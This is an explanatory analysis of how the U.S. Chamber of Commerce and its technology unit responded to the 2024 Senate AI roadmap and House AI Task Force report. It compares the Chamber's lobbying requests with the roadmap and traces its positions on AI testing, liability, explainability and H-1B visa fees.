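# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to the 2024 Senate AI roadmap and House AI Task Force report

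## What did the Chamber want from Congress before the two reports appeared?

In 2024, two bipartisan groups of lawmakers in the U.S. Congress published plans for artificial intelligence (AI). Four senators released a 31-page policy roadmap on 15 May, and a House task force released a 253-page report on 17 December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, welcomed both in short public statements. By then it had spent more than a year telling Congress what it wanted on AI, and the statements are hard to judge without knowing those requests.

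The Chamber was founded in 1912, and its members range from small businesses and local chambers of commerce to industry associations and global corporations, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *About Us* page. Braseth, writing for OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, put its lobbying spending since 2015 at more than $746 million, the highest of any organisation. A disclosure filed with the U.S. Senate (2024) shows $19.08 million for the last three months of 2023 alone. Those sums cover every subject the Chamber lobbies on, and the nearest measure for AI is the number of lobbyists. *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024), by the consumer group Public Citizen, ranked the Chamber first, with 81 lobbyists on AI-related issues in 2023, ahead of the software companies Intuit (64) and Microsoft (60). The Chamber was still first in 2025, with 91, in Public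 Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Public Citizen flagged any lobbying disclosure that mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers, so its counts show how many lobbyists the Chamber had available, not how much of their time went to AI.

The Chamber's technology policy unit, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), issued both of the 2024 responses. It represents technology companies and firms in other industries that use their products. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Our Mission* page, C_TEC runs standing working groups of member companies (including one on AI), holds discussions with members of Congress, and arranges "off the record" meetings between companies and the commissioners of regulatory agencies. It also drafts legislation, and in February 2019 it gave Congress a model data privacy bill written with its members.

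### The AI Commission

The Chamber bases its AI policy on a report from a body it set up in 2022, the Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation (the AI Commission). Former House members John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a New Jersey Republican, led it. Of the ten other commissioners, five worked for companies (Salesforce, LiveRamp, Bank of America, IBM and LinkedIn), three for think tanks and two for universities. None came from a labour union or a consumer group. Over about a year, the commissioners held five field hearings, in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington, heard 87 witnesses and made three requests for written comment. They published their conclusions in March 2023 in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* (2023).

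The Commission was close to the Chamber, although the Chamber calls it independent and a notice on the report's cover attributes the contents to the Commission alone. When the Commission requested comment on how the law should define AI, C_TEC objected that several existing definitions were broad enough to cover almost any modern software. It wanted a definition limited to software that learns and adapts over time. The commissioners then recommended a definition focused on such systems and cited C_TEC's submission as their source.

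On regulation they set out five principles, or pillars. *Efficiency* means starting with existing law. Statutes on discrimination, consumer protection, copyright and privacy bind a company whether or not it uses AI, and policymakers should enforce them and identify where they fall short (a legal gap analysis) before drafting new ones. *Neutrality* means that laws should address the uses of AI and their results, not the technology itself. *Proportionality* means that rules written to fill a legal gap should match the size of the risk. *Collegiality* means that each agency handles AI in its own field while all of them coordinate, with common definitions and standards. *Flexibility* means preferring voluntary codes and best practices, which industry, technical experts, civil society and government would write together, because statutes go out of date quickly.

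All five follow the rule that new law should only fill gaps in existing law. The commissioners illustrated it with deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings. Almost every state had a law against sharing intimate images of a person without consent, but few laws dealt with fabricated ones. The commissioners proposed adding deepfakes to the existing laws. They cited the early internet industry as a precedent because they thought heavy regulation at the start might have stalled it. But they expected existing law to fail in places because of AI's speed and scale, and they listed who is ultimately liable for harm among the questions lawmakers still had to answer.

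The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be ‘top priority’ for Congress* presented the commission's report as a call for rules, and some of the report's text supports that reading. The commissioners warned that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy" and could diminish individual rights. But they also predicted that the country "will largely rely on self-policing and self-regulation". The two statements are consistent only if "regulate" mostly means enforcing current law and agreeing on voluntary standards, with new statutes as the exception.

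The Chamber's later wording put less emphasis on regulation. Quaadman (2023), an executive vice president of C_TEC, sent the report to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, and C_TEC sent it to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in December. In the December letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) repeated the Commission's warning about harm to the economy almost word for word, but it now attributed the harm to a failure to "best position the United States as the global leader" and omitted the reference to individual rights. One letter is weak evidence of a change of policy, but it does show that the Chamber preferred to emphasize the Commission's message about U.S. leadership when writing to Congress.

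### Risk-based rules, sector-specific rules and preemption

A risk-based approach sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. A spam filter might need no special rules, while an employer might have to test applicant-screening software for bias before relying on it. The commissioners admitted that someone has to define and rank the risks, and that the ranking will change over time. They also saw it as an advantage that the approach would bring the United States closer to the AI Act that the European Union was then drafting. But the Chamber was among those lobbying on AI in 2024, and ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that most of those lobbyists were trying to convince Washington that it did not need to follow the EU.

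Sector-specific regulation is part of the explanation. It leaves AI to the agencies that already oversee each industry, so the Food and Drug Administration would judge an AI tool that reads medical scans, and banking regulators would judge a model that scores loan applicants. There would be no single AI regulator and no general AI law. The EU also ranks uses of AI by risk, but in one law for all industries. An organisation can therefore favour risk-based rules and still oppose the European version. The Chamber's response to the House report, *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), describes the Chamber's position as a "sector-specific, risk-based approach".

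Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For example, if Congress required companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and the law preempted state law, a stricter California rule would no longer apply. A milder form, floor preemption, would make the federal rule a minimum and let California's stand. Neither the Commission's five pillars nor the requests the Chamber sent to Congress in September 2023 include preemption.

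### The nine recommendations

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) made nine recommendations in a letter to all members of Congress on 14 September 2023, the day after the Senate held the first of its expert meetings on AI.

| Subject | What the recommendation would create |
|---|---|
| 1. Coordination | An office of Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Emerging Technology |
| 2. Existing law | A report to Congress listing the laws and regulations that apply to AI, and the possible gaps |
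| 3. Research access | Legal authority and money for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme giving researchers computing power and data |
| 4. Related technologies | Research funding for quantum computing and similar fields, including money for programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act |
| 5. Fraud | An inventory of agencies' powers to pursue fraud that uses deepfakes or cloned voices, and of the resources they need |
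| 6. Education | National Science Foundation reports with guidelines on AI, first for schools and then for colleges and universities |
| 7. Workers | A Commerce Department survey of labour needs, with recommended training and re-skilling programmes |
| 8. Immigration | More work visas for highly skilled technology workers |
| 9. Patents | More technology, training and expertise for the Patent and Trademark Office, to speed the review of AI applications |

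The nine requests would produce a new office, several studies, more federal spending and more visas, but none would by itself place a new duty on a company that builds or sells AI. The fraud recommendation comes closest to enforcement. In it, the Chamber asked the government to prosecute offenders while avoiding "burdensome rules for the legitimate development of technology". The inventory of existing law could still have led to new duties if it had revealed gaps and Congress had chosen to fill them. Several of the other requests, on training, visas and the patent office, come directly from the AI Commission.

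The Assistant Secretary was the Chamber's first and most ambitious recommendation. The Chamber argued that the National Security Council already coordinated the government's work on security matters, but nobody did the same for the rest of AI policy. The new official would coordinate policy across the executive branch, bring agencies together, and find and remove overlaps between their rules and what the Chamber called "dead zones", where no agency was acting. The official would also write the inventory of existing law described in the second recommendation. The Chamber wanted work on the inventory to begin at once and suggested that Commerce Department staff start it before the post existed.

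The Assistant Secretary would also work with the State Department in talks on a global framework for AI and on emerging technology agreements other than security agreements, providing the domestic viewpoint. This would have given the Commerce Department an established role in negotiations that diplomats would otherwise lead.

The Chamber did not propose giving the office power to license AI models, write binding rules or impose fines, which is consistent with leaving regulation to the agency for each industry. The proposal's weak point is that the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission do not answer to the Commerce Department, and the Chamber did not explain how an assistant secretary could eliminate an overlap if one of them declined to give way. The AI Commission had looked at the same problem and suggested a committee of agencies under a lead agency, modeled on the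 Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. The commissioners added that such a committee would work only if each member had real authority and dedicated resources inside its own agency. The Chamber's version is simpler and gives businesses one official to deal with, but it omits that condition.

The Chamber also asked for a public comment process on the inventory of existing law, the education reports and the workforce strategy. This would have given business a formal way to contribute. With C_TEC's staff and working groups, the Chamber was well placed to submit comments.

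The Chamber's C_TEC repeated all nine items on the list in its December 2023 letter to the House committee, and Richards (2024), then C_TEC's executive director for policy, cited them when assessing the Senate roadmap.

### How Congress produced the two documents

Four senators produced the Senate roadmap: Democrats Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. That autumn they held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts, on subjects including the workforce, elections, privacy and liability, and national security. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group’s AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost*, the forums took place behind closed doors, and other senators could attend but only the four organisers could ask questions.

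The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists other trade associations among its participants, but not the Chamber. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council attended the forum on high-impact uses of AI, and Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association attended the one on privacy and liability. Little can be inferred from the Chamber's absence, because the senators' press release, carried in Giant FM's *Following Historic AI Insight Forums Over the Past Year, Young, Schumer, Rounds*, mentions "hundreds of stakeholder meetings" besides the forums, and the Chamber had written to every senator the day after the first one. IBM, whose chief privacy officer had sat on the AI Commission, sent its chief executive to that first forum.

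The House process was more formal. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the Task Force in February 2024 and each appointed twelve members, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from Jeffries' office. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The members consulted the House committees responsible for each subject.

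Evidence of contact between the Chamber and the Task Force is indirect. C_TEC sent its December 2023 letter to a standing committee, two months before the Task Force existed. C_TEC also hosted Obernolte, the Task Force's chairman, for a public conversation on data privacy and AI, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page advertises without a clear date. The Chamber therefore knew Obernolte and could probably reach him easily. But neither item establishes that it met with the Task Force or wrote to it, and its statement welcoming the finished report did not claim that it had contributed.

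Neither document has legal force. The senators mostly "encouraged" committees to consider or develop legislation, and IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* reports that they meant their recommendations as a starting point. The Task Force delivered its report in the last weeks of a Congress, and bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. Don Beyer, a Democratic member, later said that all 24 members had endorsed 14 legislative proposals. Some had cleared their committees, but they never reached a full House vote, "for strange but real reasons". Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) reports that, in June 2025, the Task Force's legislative recommendations had yet to make progress in the new Congress.

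## What did the Chamber endorse and criticise in the Senate roadmap?

C_TEC responded to the roadmap on 22 May 2024, a week after the senators released it, in a post of fewer than 500 words by Michael Richards. Richards called the roadmap "a significant step forward" and wrote that many of the more than 80 recommendations he counted matched positions "long championed by the Chamber". He specifically praised four: NAIRR, legal gap analysis, funding for the CHIPS and Science Act, and immigration of highly skilled workers. He was concerned that the roadmap lacked "a cohesive international strategy on AI" and did not address how the federal government would obtain the expertise it needs. The post does not mention the roadmap's proposals about model risk, liability and transparency, or its call for a federal privacy law.

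### The four endorsements

The roadmap matches the Chamber's requests most closely on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The Chamber had asked Congress to authorize and fund the programme. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group called for both through the CREATE AI Act, and also wanted to expand the programme so that researchers in all 50 states could take part.

The endorsement of CHIPS funding is also accurate, though Richards described the act mainly as a way to build semiconductor capacity. The senators wanted to fund accounts that are mostly for science and training, including the National Science Foundation's technology directorate, the Commerce Department's regional technology hubs, advanced computing research at the Energy Department's laboratories, and programmes that train technicians. They separately requested research on future AI chips. The Chamber's letter had also focused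 on research, especially quantum computing, so the roadmap's list fits the Chamber's request better than Richards' description does.

The Chamber and the senators agreed on the general direction of immigration policy but on little else. The senators asked committees to consider legislation to improve immigration rules for "high-skilled STEM workers" (people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics), but did not say whether that meant more visas, faster processing or different selection rules. The Chamber wanted greater access to both temporary and permanent work visas. Richards called the passage "another step in the right direction", and its wording is too vague to support much stronger praise.

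The Chamber endorsed the roadmap's call for legal gap analysis, but its description differs from the senators' wording. Richards wrote that the roadmap calls on committees to determine where current law falls short on AI and recommends that they draft legislation to fill the gaps. The senators only encouraged committees to "consider identifying" gaps, but they went further than Richards described on legislation. They wanted any new legislation to give regulators the information they need for enforcement and, where necessary, to impose "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI", such as requirements on transparency, explainability (being able to account for why a system produced a result), and testing and evaluation. They also warned that an opaque system may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated decision works.

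Richards's post said that the senators wanted gaps in existing law filled, but left out that filling them might mean new duties for companies. The omission doesn't make the Chamber inconsistent, because its AI Commission had also accepted new rules where existing law fails, in proportion to the risk, and the senators' requirements would apply to particular uses of AI and only where needed. But the post is evidence only that the Chamber supported the review of existing law, not that it supported the requirements that could follow.

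Richards also missed the senators' support for a report by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, identifying significant federal statutes and regulations that affect AI innovation. That report would be closer to the single inventory the Chamber had requested than separate reviews by Senate committees. It would be narrower in one respect, because a study of what affects innovation could find burdensome rules without finding places where the law fails to protect people.

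### The two complaints

In the roadmap's international proposals, the senators wanted agencies to have the authority to negotiate AI agreements with allies, and legislation to set up or join international research institutes with like-minded countries. On trade, they called for free movement of information across borders, protection against forced transfers of American technology, and open markets for digital goods. They also proposed frameworks for deciding when to restrict exports of powerful AI systems.

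The word "cohesive" makes Richards's complaint more defensible than a claim that the senators ignored the rest of the world, which would be wrong. These items are spread through a long section on national security, and the senators did not rank them or explain how they fit together. Some could conflict. For example, an export control on an advanced model restricts the same digital trade that another item promotes, and the roadmap names no official to resolve the conflict.

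The Chamber's proposed Assistant Secretary of Commerce would have been such an official. The roadmap contains no equivalent, which probably prompted the first complaint, although Richards did not mention the proposal in the post.

The Chamber's complaint about expertise is weaker, because the senators asked committees to consider how to make more use of existing routes into government, including the U.S. Digital Service, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Presidential Management Fellows. They also supported training for current federal employees. They were more specific about defence and intelligence, where they supported career paths in digital engineering, quicker security clearances for AI specialists, and ways for experienced people to enter the military at senior levels. They also wanted the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls to have enough staff.

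The rest of the complaint concerns civilian agencies. The roadmap set no hiring targets for them and proposed no new pay scales or hiring powers, so a food or banking regulator would find little in it about competing with technology companies for staff. This matters for the Chamber's position because sector-specific regulation depends on each agency understanding the AI in its own industry. The lack of an Assistant Secretary accounts for less of this complaint, since the Chamber had described that official as a coordinator and negotiator, and its most direct request for expertise was for the Patent and Trademark Office.

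### The nine recommendations against the roadmap

The table compares the roadmap with the nine recommendations in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's September 2023 letter. "Met" means the senators asked for substantially the same thing, whether or not Congress later acted.

| Chamber's recommendation | Result | Passage in the roadmap that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Emerging Technology | Absent | No new coordinating official. The senators ask committees to work together and the executive branch to keep Congress informed. |
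| 2. Report on existing AI law and its gaps | Partly met | Committees should consider identifying gaps, and the Comptroller General should report on laws affecting AI innovation. No single inventory covers both. |
| 3. NAIRR | Met | Authorize it through the CREATE AI Act and fund it. |
| 4. Quantum and related research, including CHIPS programmes | Met | Fund the CHIPS and Science Act accounts "not yet fully funded", particularly those related to AI. |
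| 5. Inventory of powers to fight AI fraud | Partly met | Explore ways to "deter the use of AI to perpetrate fraud and deception". No inventory of powers or resources. |
| 6. National Science Foundation guidelines on AI in education | Absent | Money for the foundation's education programmes and a public awareness campaign, but no guidelines for schools or colleges. |
| 7. Commerce Department survey of labour needs, with training programmes | Partly met | Legislation on training, and support for a bill under which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would measure automation's effects on jobs. |
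| 8. More visas for skilled technology workers | Partly met | Consider legislation to improve immigration for STEM workers. No commitment to more visas. |
| 9. Resources for the Patent and Trademark Office | Absent | Review the office's reports on AI and intellectual property, and act "as deemed appropriate". No extra money or staff. |

The roadmap meets two recommendations, partly meets four and omits three. Some of these marks are debatable. The fourth recommendation could be marked down to "partly met", because the senators mention quantum computing only in passing, and education could get partial credit, since the roadmap would fund the National Science Foundation's existing programmes.

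Richards' four endorsements cover both recommendations that were met and two of the four that were partly met. The post does not mention fraud or worker training, although both would have helped the case that the roadmap followed the Chamber's priorities. The omission of training is stranger because the post has an item headed "Preparing the AI Workforce", which discusses only immigration and omits the senators' proposals for retraining Americans.

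The roadmap differs from the Chamber's recommendations partly because the senators were writing mainly to Senate committees and left many details to them, whereas the Chamber usually named an executive agency and a task for it. That may explain why the roadmap omits the education guidelines. It is a less convincing explanation for the absence of patent office funding, since the senators named other offices that needed money, including the AI Safety Institute.

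### The $32 billion target and other reactions

The post does not mention the roadmap's main spending target, which was at least $32 billion a year in federal funding for non-defence AI innovation. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted to reach that level as soon as possible. It took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body, which had proposed $8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026 onwards. According to the senators, everyone at their forum on innovation agreed that the government should spend at least $32 billion a year. The senators also proposed emergency appropriations, outside the ordinary annual budget, to close the gap between current spending and the target. Congress passed no such bill before its term ended in January 2025.

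NAIRR and the CHIPS accounts were both on the list of priorities for that emergency money, so the Chamber endorsed two parts of the spending plan without endorsing the $32 billion total. Its silence on the total is not necessarily an objection. The nine recommendations had not proposed any spending figures either, and a short post meant to show agreement did not need to address one.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, was more enthusiastic. Its president, Linda Moore, praised "robust funding" for NAIRR, the regional technology hubs, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's laboratories and the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. She also welcomed the measures on training and attracting foreign talent, and the statement contains no criticism of the roadmap. Two members of TechNet's executive council, John Doerr and Steve Case, had taken part in the innovation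 forum. The Chamber and TechNet both supported NAIRR, CHIPS programmes and measures on skilled workers, but the Chamber's post does not mention the AI Safety Institute.

Civil-society groups mostly disliked the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected responses from both sides in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, including one from Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who argued that the senators had barely acknowledged AI's risks to civil rights. Venzke gave the example of tenant-screening software, which can attach one person's criminal or eviction record to someone with a similar name. Venzke argued that enforcing existing civil rights law would not be enough. The law should also require audits of automated decisions, notice to the people affected, a human alternative, and the withdrawal of systems whose harms nobody can correct.

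Richards and Venzke wanted different things from the same part of the roadmap. The Chamber thought a review of existing law was the right place to start, while Venzke thought the evidence of harm was already strong enough for Congress to write specific duties. The senators' case-by-case requirements fall somewhere between these positions. They would allow such duties but leave committees to decide whether any were necessary.

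### What happened to the four endorsed items

The CREATE AI Act cleared committees in both chambers in 2024, but neither chamber held a floor vote before the Congress ended. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. The National Science Foundation had already started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, four months before the roadmap, with computing resources from other agencies and private companies. The Trump administration kept the project in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and that September the foundation invited proposals for a centre to operate it. Researchers therefore received some of what the Chamber wanted before Congress had authorized the programme, although a pilot is less secure than a programme written into law.

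Funding for CHIPS science programmes fared worse. The 2022 act provided money for semiconductors directly, but it only authorized spending for most of its science programmes, so Congress still had to appropriate the money each year. For the National Science Foundation, the act authorized about $15.6 billion for 2024, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. For 2026, the act authorized about $17.8 billion. President Trump requested $3.9 billion, and Congress provided about $8.75 billion, about half the authorized amount. The shortfall was larger than when Richards praised the senators for wanting to close it.

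In September 2025, the White House science office asked the public to identify federal rules that hinder AI, with the aim of removing or changing them. This resembled the public comment process the Chamber had requested for its inventory of existing law, but the Chamber had also asked for a list of gaps.

A new fee for skilled-worker visas led to a lawsuit. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign specialists, usually for three to six years. Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reported that 65,000 visas are available each year, plus 20,000 for workers with advanced degrees, and that employers usually pay about $2,000 to $5,000 in fees. President Trump added a $100,000 fee for new visas in a proclamation of 19 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025).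 The new fee does not apply to people already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers.

The Chamber sued in October 2025. According to its page on the case, it argued that the fee overrides immigration law, which requires visa fees to reflect the government's processing costs. Judge Beryl Howell rejected the challenge in December, finding that the president had acted under "an express statutory grant of authority" (Fortune, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) responded that the fee made the visas "cost prohibitive", especially for small and medium-sized businesses. Raymond found that few employers had paid the fee, which is consistent with that argument, but the exemption for students also let many employers avoid it.

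The main legal question is whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is a condition on entering the country, an area where Congress has given the president wide powers, or a tax, which only Congress can authorize. The Chamber appealed within a week of losing, and it gained a new argument in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026) reports that the Chamber told the appeals court in Washington that the fee, like the tariffs, used Congress's taxing power. At the 9 March hearing, two judges seemed uneasy with the government's claim that courts could not review the fee at all, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of Ameri, et al*. That is weak evidence of how they would rule on the fee itself.

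Other challengers have had more success. On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin sided with 20 states and held that the fee was an unlawful tax, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports. In July, an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend that ruling while the government appealed. A federal judge in California also threw out the policies that put the fee into effect. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*, the judge did so because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking steps.

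Trump nevertheless renewed the order in September 2026, and it now runs until 21 September 2027 (Sen, 2026, *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs*). *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran) reports that the Chamber's appeal was still undecided at the time. The administration has also proposed a regulation that would make the fee permanent and raise it to $103,265 for new visas that count towards the annual limit. If that regulation takes effect, the Chamber could win its case against the order and still have to challenge the fee again.

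## Which of the roadmap's proposals on AI risk and liability did the Chamber resist?

Richards criticised the roadmap only for what it left out, so any evidence that the Chamber resisted its proposals has to come from other letters, comments and testimony. Most of these respond to other documents and are relevant only where those documents make proposals similar to the roadmap's. The Chamber's silence on a proposal is even weaker evidence of resistance, since a lobby may say nothing about a proposal just because its members disagree about it.

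The senators also gave the Chamber little to object to. They asked committees to consider oversight based on what AI models can do, work out when the law should require testing before release, consider whether liability rules need changing, and evaluate whether developers should have to disclose information about their training data. Their one direct request was for money for the AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding rules, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* that the senators had merely urged Congress to "analyze" risks.

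### Oversight based on what a model can do

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group heard proposals to regulate models by technical size, such as the computing power used in training, and by use. It favoured regulating them by capability. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for instance, oversight would apply even if the developer sold the model as a customer-service assistant. The senators wanted the rules to change as research advanced, and suggested using proxies for capabilities that tests could not yet measure directly.

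The Chamber preferred AI rules based on use. In a July 2024 statement to the House Financial Services Committee, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated its AI Commission's principle that laws should address applications and outcomes. Durbin (2026), testifying for the Chamber before a House subcommittee in June 2026, asked for a framework "focused on intended use", with lighter rules for routine business analytics than for decisions about healthcare, housing or employment. Under that framework, the customer-service assistant would probably face light rules despite its knowledge of weapons. This approach conflicts in principle with a capabilities-based regime, although the Chamber did not reject such a regime by name in either document.

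The Chamber came closest to addressing such a regime in September 2024, when it commented on draft NIST guidelines for dual-use foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that people could also use to cause serious harm. The AI Safety Institute wrote the draft as voluntary guidance for developers. In its comments of 9 September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that the draft put "unrealistic responsibilities" on developers and ignored everyone else involved, such as a company that adapts a model for its own product. It asked NIST to set out each party's duties. The objection has some merit because a developer cannot foresee or control every later use, but only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

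The Chamber also wanted NIST to judge models by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what existing technology makes possible. A model adds little danger if it repeats instructions that an ordinary web search turns up. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had recommended this standard that July for models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are widely available. The standard could lead to lighter rules, but applying it requires testing what a model can do, so it is compatible with the senators' approach. The disagreement would be over how much added danger justifies a rule.

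The Chamber also warned that the draft could restrict businesses' access to the best open-source models. It supported documenting misuse risks, but asked NIST to make clear that companies would not have to publish the documents, because these could reveal how a company guards against misuse. The senators also wanted to protect proprietary information, so this request does not clearly conflict with the roadmap. Security is a good reason not to publish details that would help an attacker, but a much weaker reason to keep the documents from a regulator or an independent auditor. The Chamber did not discuss sharing the documents only with regulators or auditors.

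The Chamber complained that the draft did not explain how to do red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for guidelines on the practice.

### Testing before release

The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that did not meet industry standards. They also asked committees to develop a framework specifying when the law should require an evaluation before release.

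The Chamber supported testing as a voluntary practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told NIST in February that guidance on red-teaming should differ by industry and risk, and suggested that it cover how far a company could rely on its suppliers' tests. It worried that a single framework would require staff and money that smaller businesses lacked. Richards (2025) later praised NIST's work towards a voluntary standard for testing and evaluating AI. In October 2025, the Chamber asked the White House science office for narrow exemptions from criminal law so that testers could check whether models produce child sexual abuse material (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

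The Chamber's clearest objection to compulsory testing came in October 2026, in response to a New York City Council bill that would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz (2026) wrote for the Chamber in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that this requirement could become "a pre-deployment approval system" and hold back widely used, low-risk tools. The Chamber recommended limiting the obligations to clearly defined high-risk uses and replacing mandatory approval with risk assessment and documentation.

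The New York bill went much further than the roadmap, so the testimony does not show that the Chamber would oppose compulsory tests for a few very capable models. But under the Chamber's proposed replacement, even for high-risk uses, a company would assess and document the risks without needing anyone's approval to release the product.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed nearly the reverse in its response to the roadmap. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would have to prove them suitable for release, and independent auditors could block a release over a significant unresolved risk. Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer can release a system when the evidence is unclear, which the Chamber's plan would allow and the institute's would not.

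### Liability

The roadmap noted that AI products act with varying degrees of autonomy, which makes it hard to decide who is legally responsible for harm. The senators asked committees to consider whether developers, deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use) and end users needed new or clearer liability standards, and how to enforce them. The Chamber did not respond to this request in its 2024 comments to NIST or its letters to the committees. Its later filings favour narrower liability in two areas.

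In its October 2025 comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that discrimination claims involving AI should require proof of intent. Disparate impact, where a practice produces worse results for a protected group regardless of intent, would not be enough. Claimants would also have to show that the model had used information about the protected characteristic. The Chamber said that statistical differences can have harmless causes, and that companies might abandon useful models for fear of lawsuits. However, a hiring model can unintentionally disadvantage a group through related information, such as postcodes. An applicant harmed this way would have a much weaker claim under the Chamber's rule.

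Tomkowitz also opposed New York proposals to let individuals sue and to pay bounties to whistleblowers, arguing that they could encourage speculative litigation without making AI safer. The Chamber did support protecting employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith.

Congress is still debating the senators' question. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks in September about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. The Chamber appears to have taken no public position on either. Its objection to private lawsuits applies directly to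 the House draft but less clearly to the duty of care, which a government official would oversee.

### Training data and explanations

The Chamber's 2024 comments to NIST and letters to the committees do not address whether developers should have to disclose their training data. Its request to keep misuse documents private concerned different information. In October 2025, it supported clear, auditable controls on the origin of training data in sensitive government systems, and a voluntary approach to building trust in data. These positions suggest it would prefer to avoid a general disclosure law, but they do not explicitly oppose one.

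The disagreement over explainability is better documented. The senators' warning about opaque systems applies to lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. The Chamber told the White House that this rule limits the use of complex models whose results are hard to interpret, and proposed an "explainability safe harbor" for lenders that use such models under their own internal controls. It said lenders would still meet the act's transparency requirements, but did not explain how they would get specific reasons from these models.

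### The AI Safety Institute

The roadmap included the AI Safety Institute among its priorities for emergency funding. Congress then considered two bills to give the Institute a basis in law. The Chamber wrote to the two responsible committees but did not ask them to pass either bill.

On 30 July 2024, the day before a Senate Commerce Committee vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) backed one AI-related bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which dealt with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Hill Heat (2024) lists eight other bills with AI in their titles that the committee approved at the same meeting. On 11 September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the House Science Committee to approve two bills, one on NAIRR and one on help for small businesses. That committee also approved a bill for the Institute, which Obernolte and Lieu, the heads of the House Task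 Force, had led.

| Bill | Subject | Requested in the Chamber's letter? |
|---|---|---|
| **Senate Commerce Committee, July** | | |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 4569) | Intimate images and deepfakes | Yes |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | AI Safety Institute | No |
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | NAIRR | No |
| VET AI Act (S. 4769) | Validation and evaluation of AI | No |
| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | AI testing | No |
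| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Research and accountability | No |
| Three further bills (S. 4394, S. 4487, S. 4596) | AI education, small business training and public awareness | No |
| **House Science Committee, September** | | |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077) | NAIRR | Yes |
| Small Business AI Advancement Act (H.R. 9197) | NIST resources for small businesses | Yes |
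| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | AI Safety Institute | No |

The July letter's omission of the Institute is poor evidence of opposition. The letter also omits the CREATE AI Act, although NAIRR was among the Chamber's nine recommendations and the Chamber supported the House version of the act six weeks later. The September letter, which also leaves out the Institute, is slightly more informative. The small business bill would also have given NIST new work on AI, so the Chamber evidently had no general objection to a larger role for NIST.

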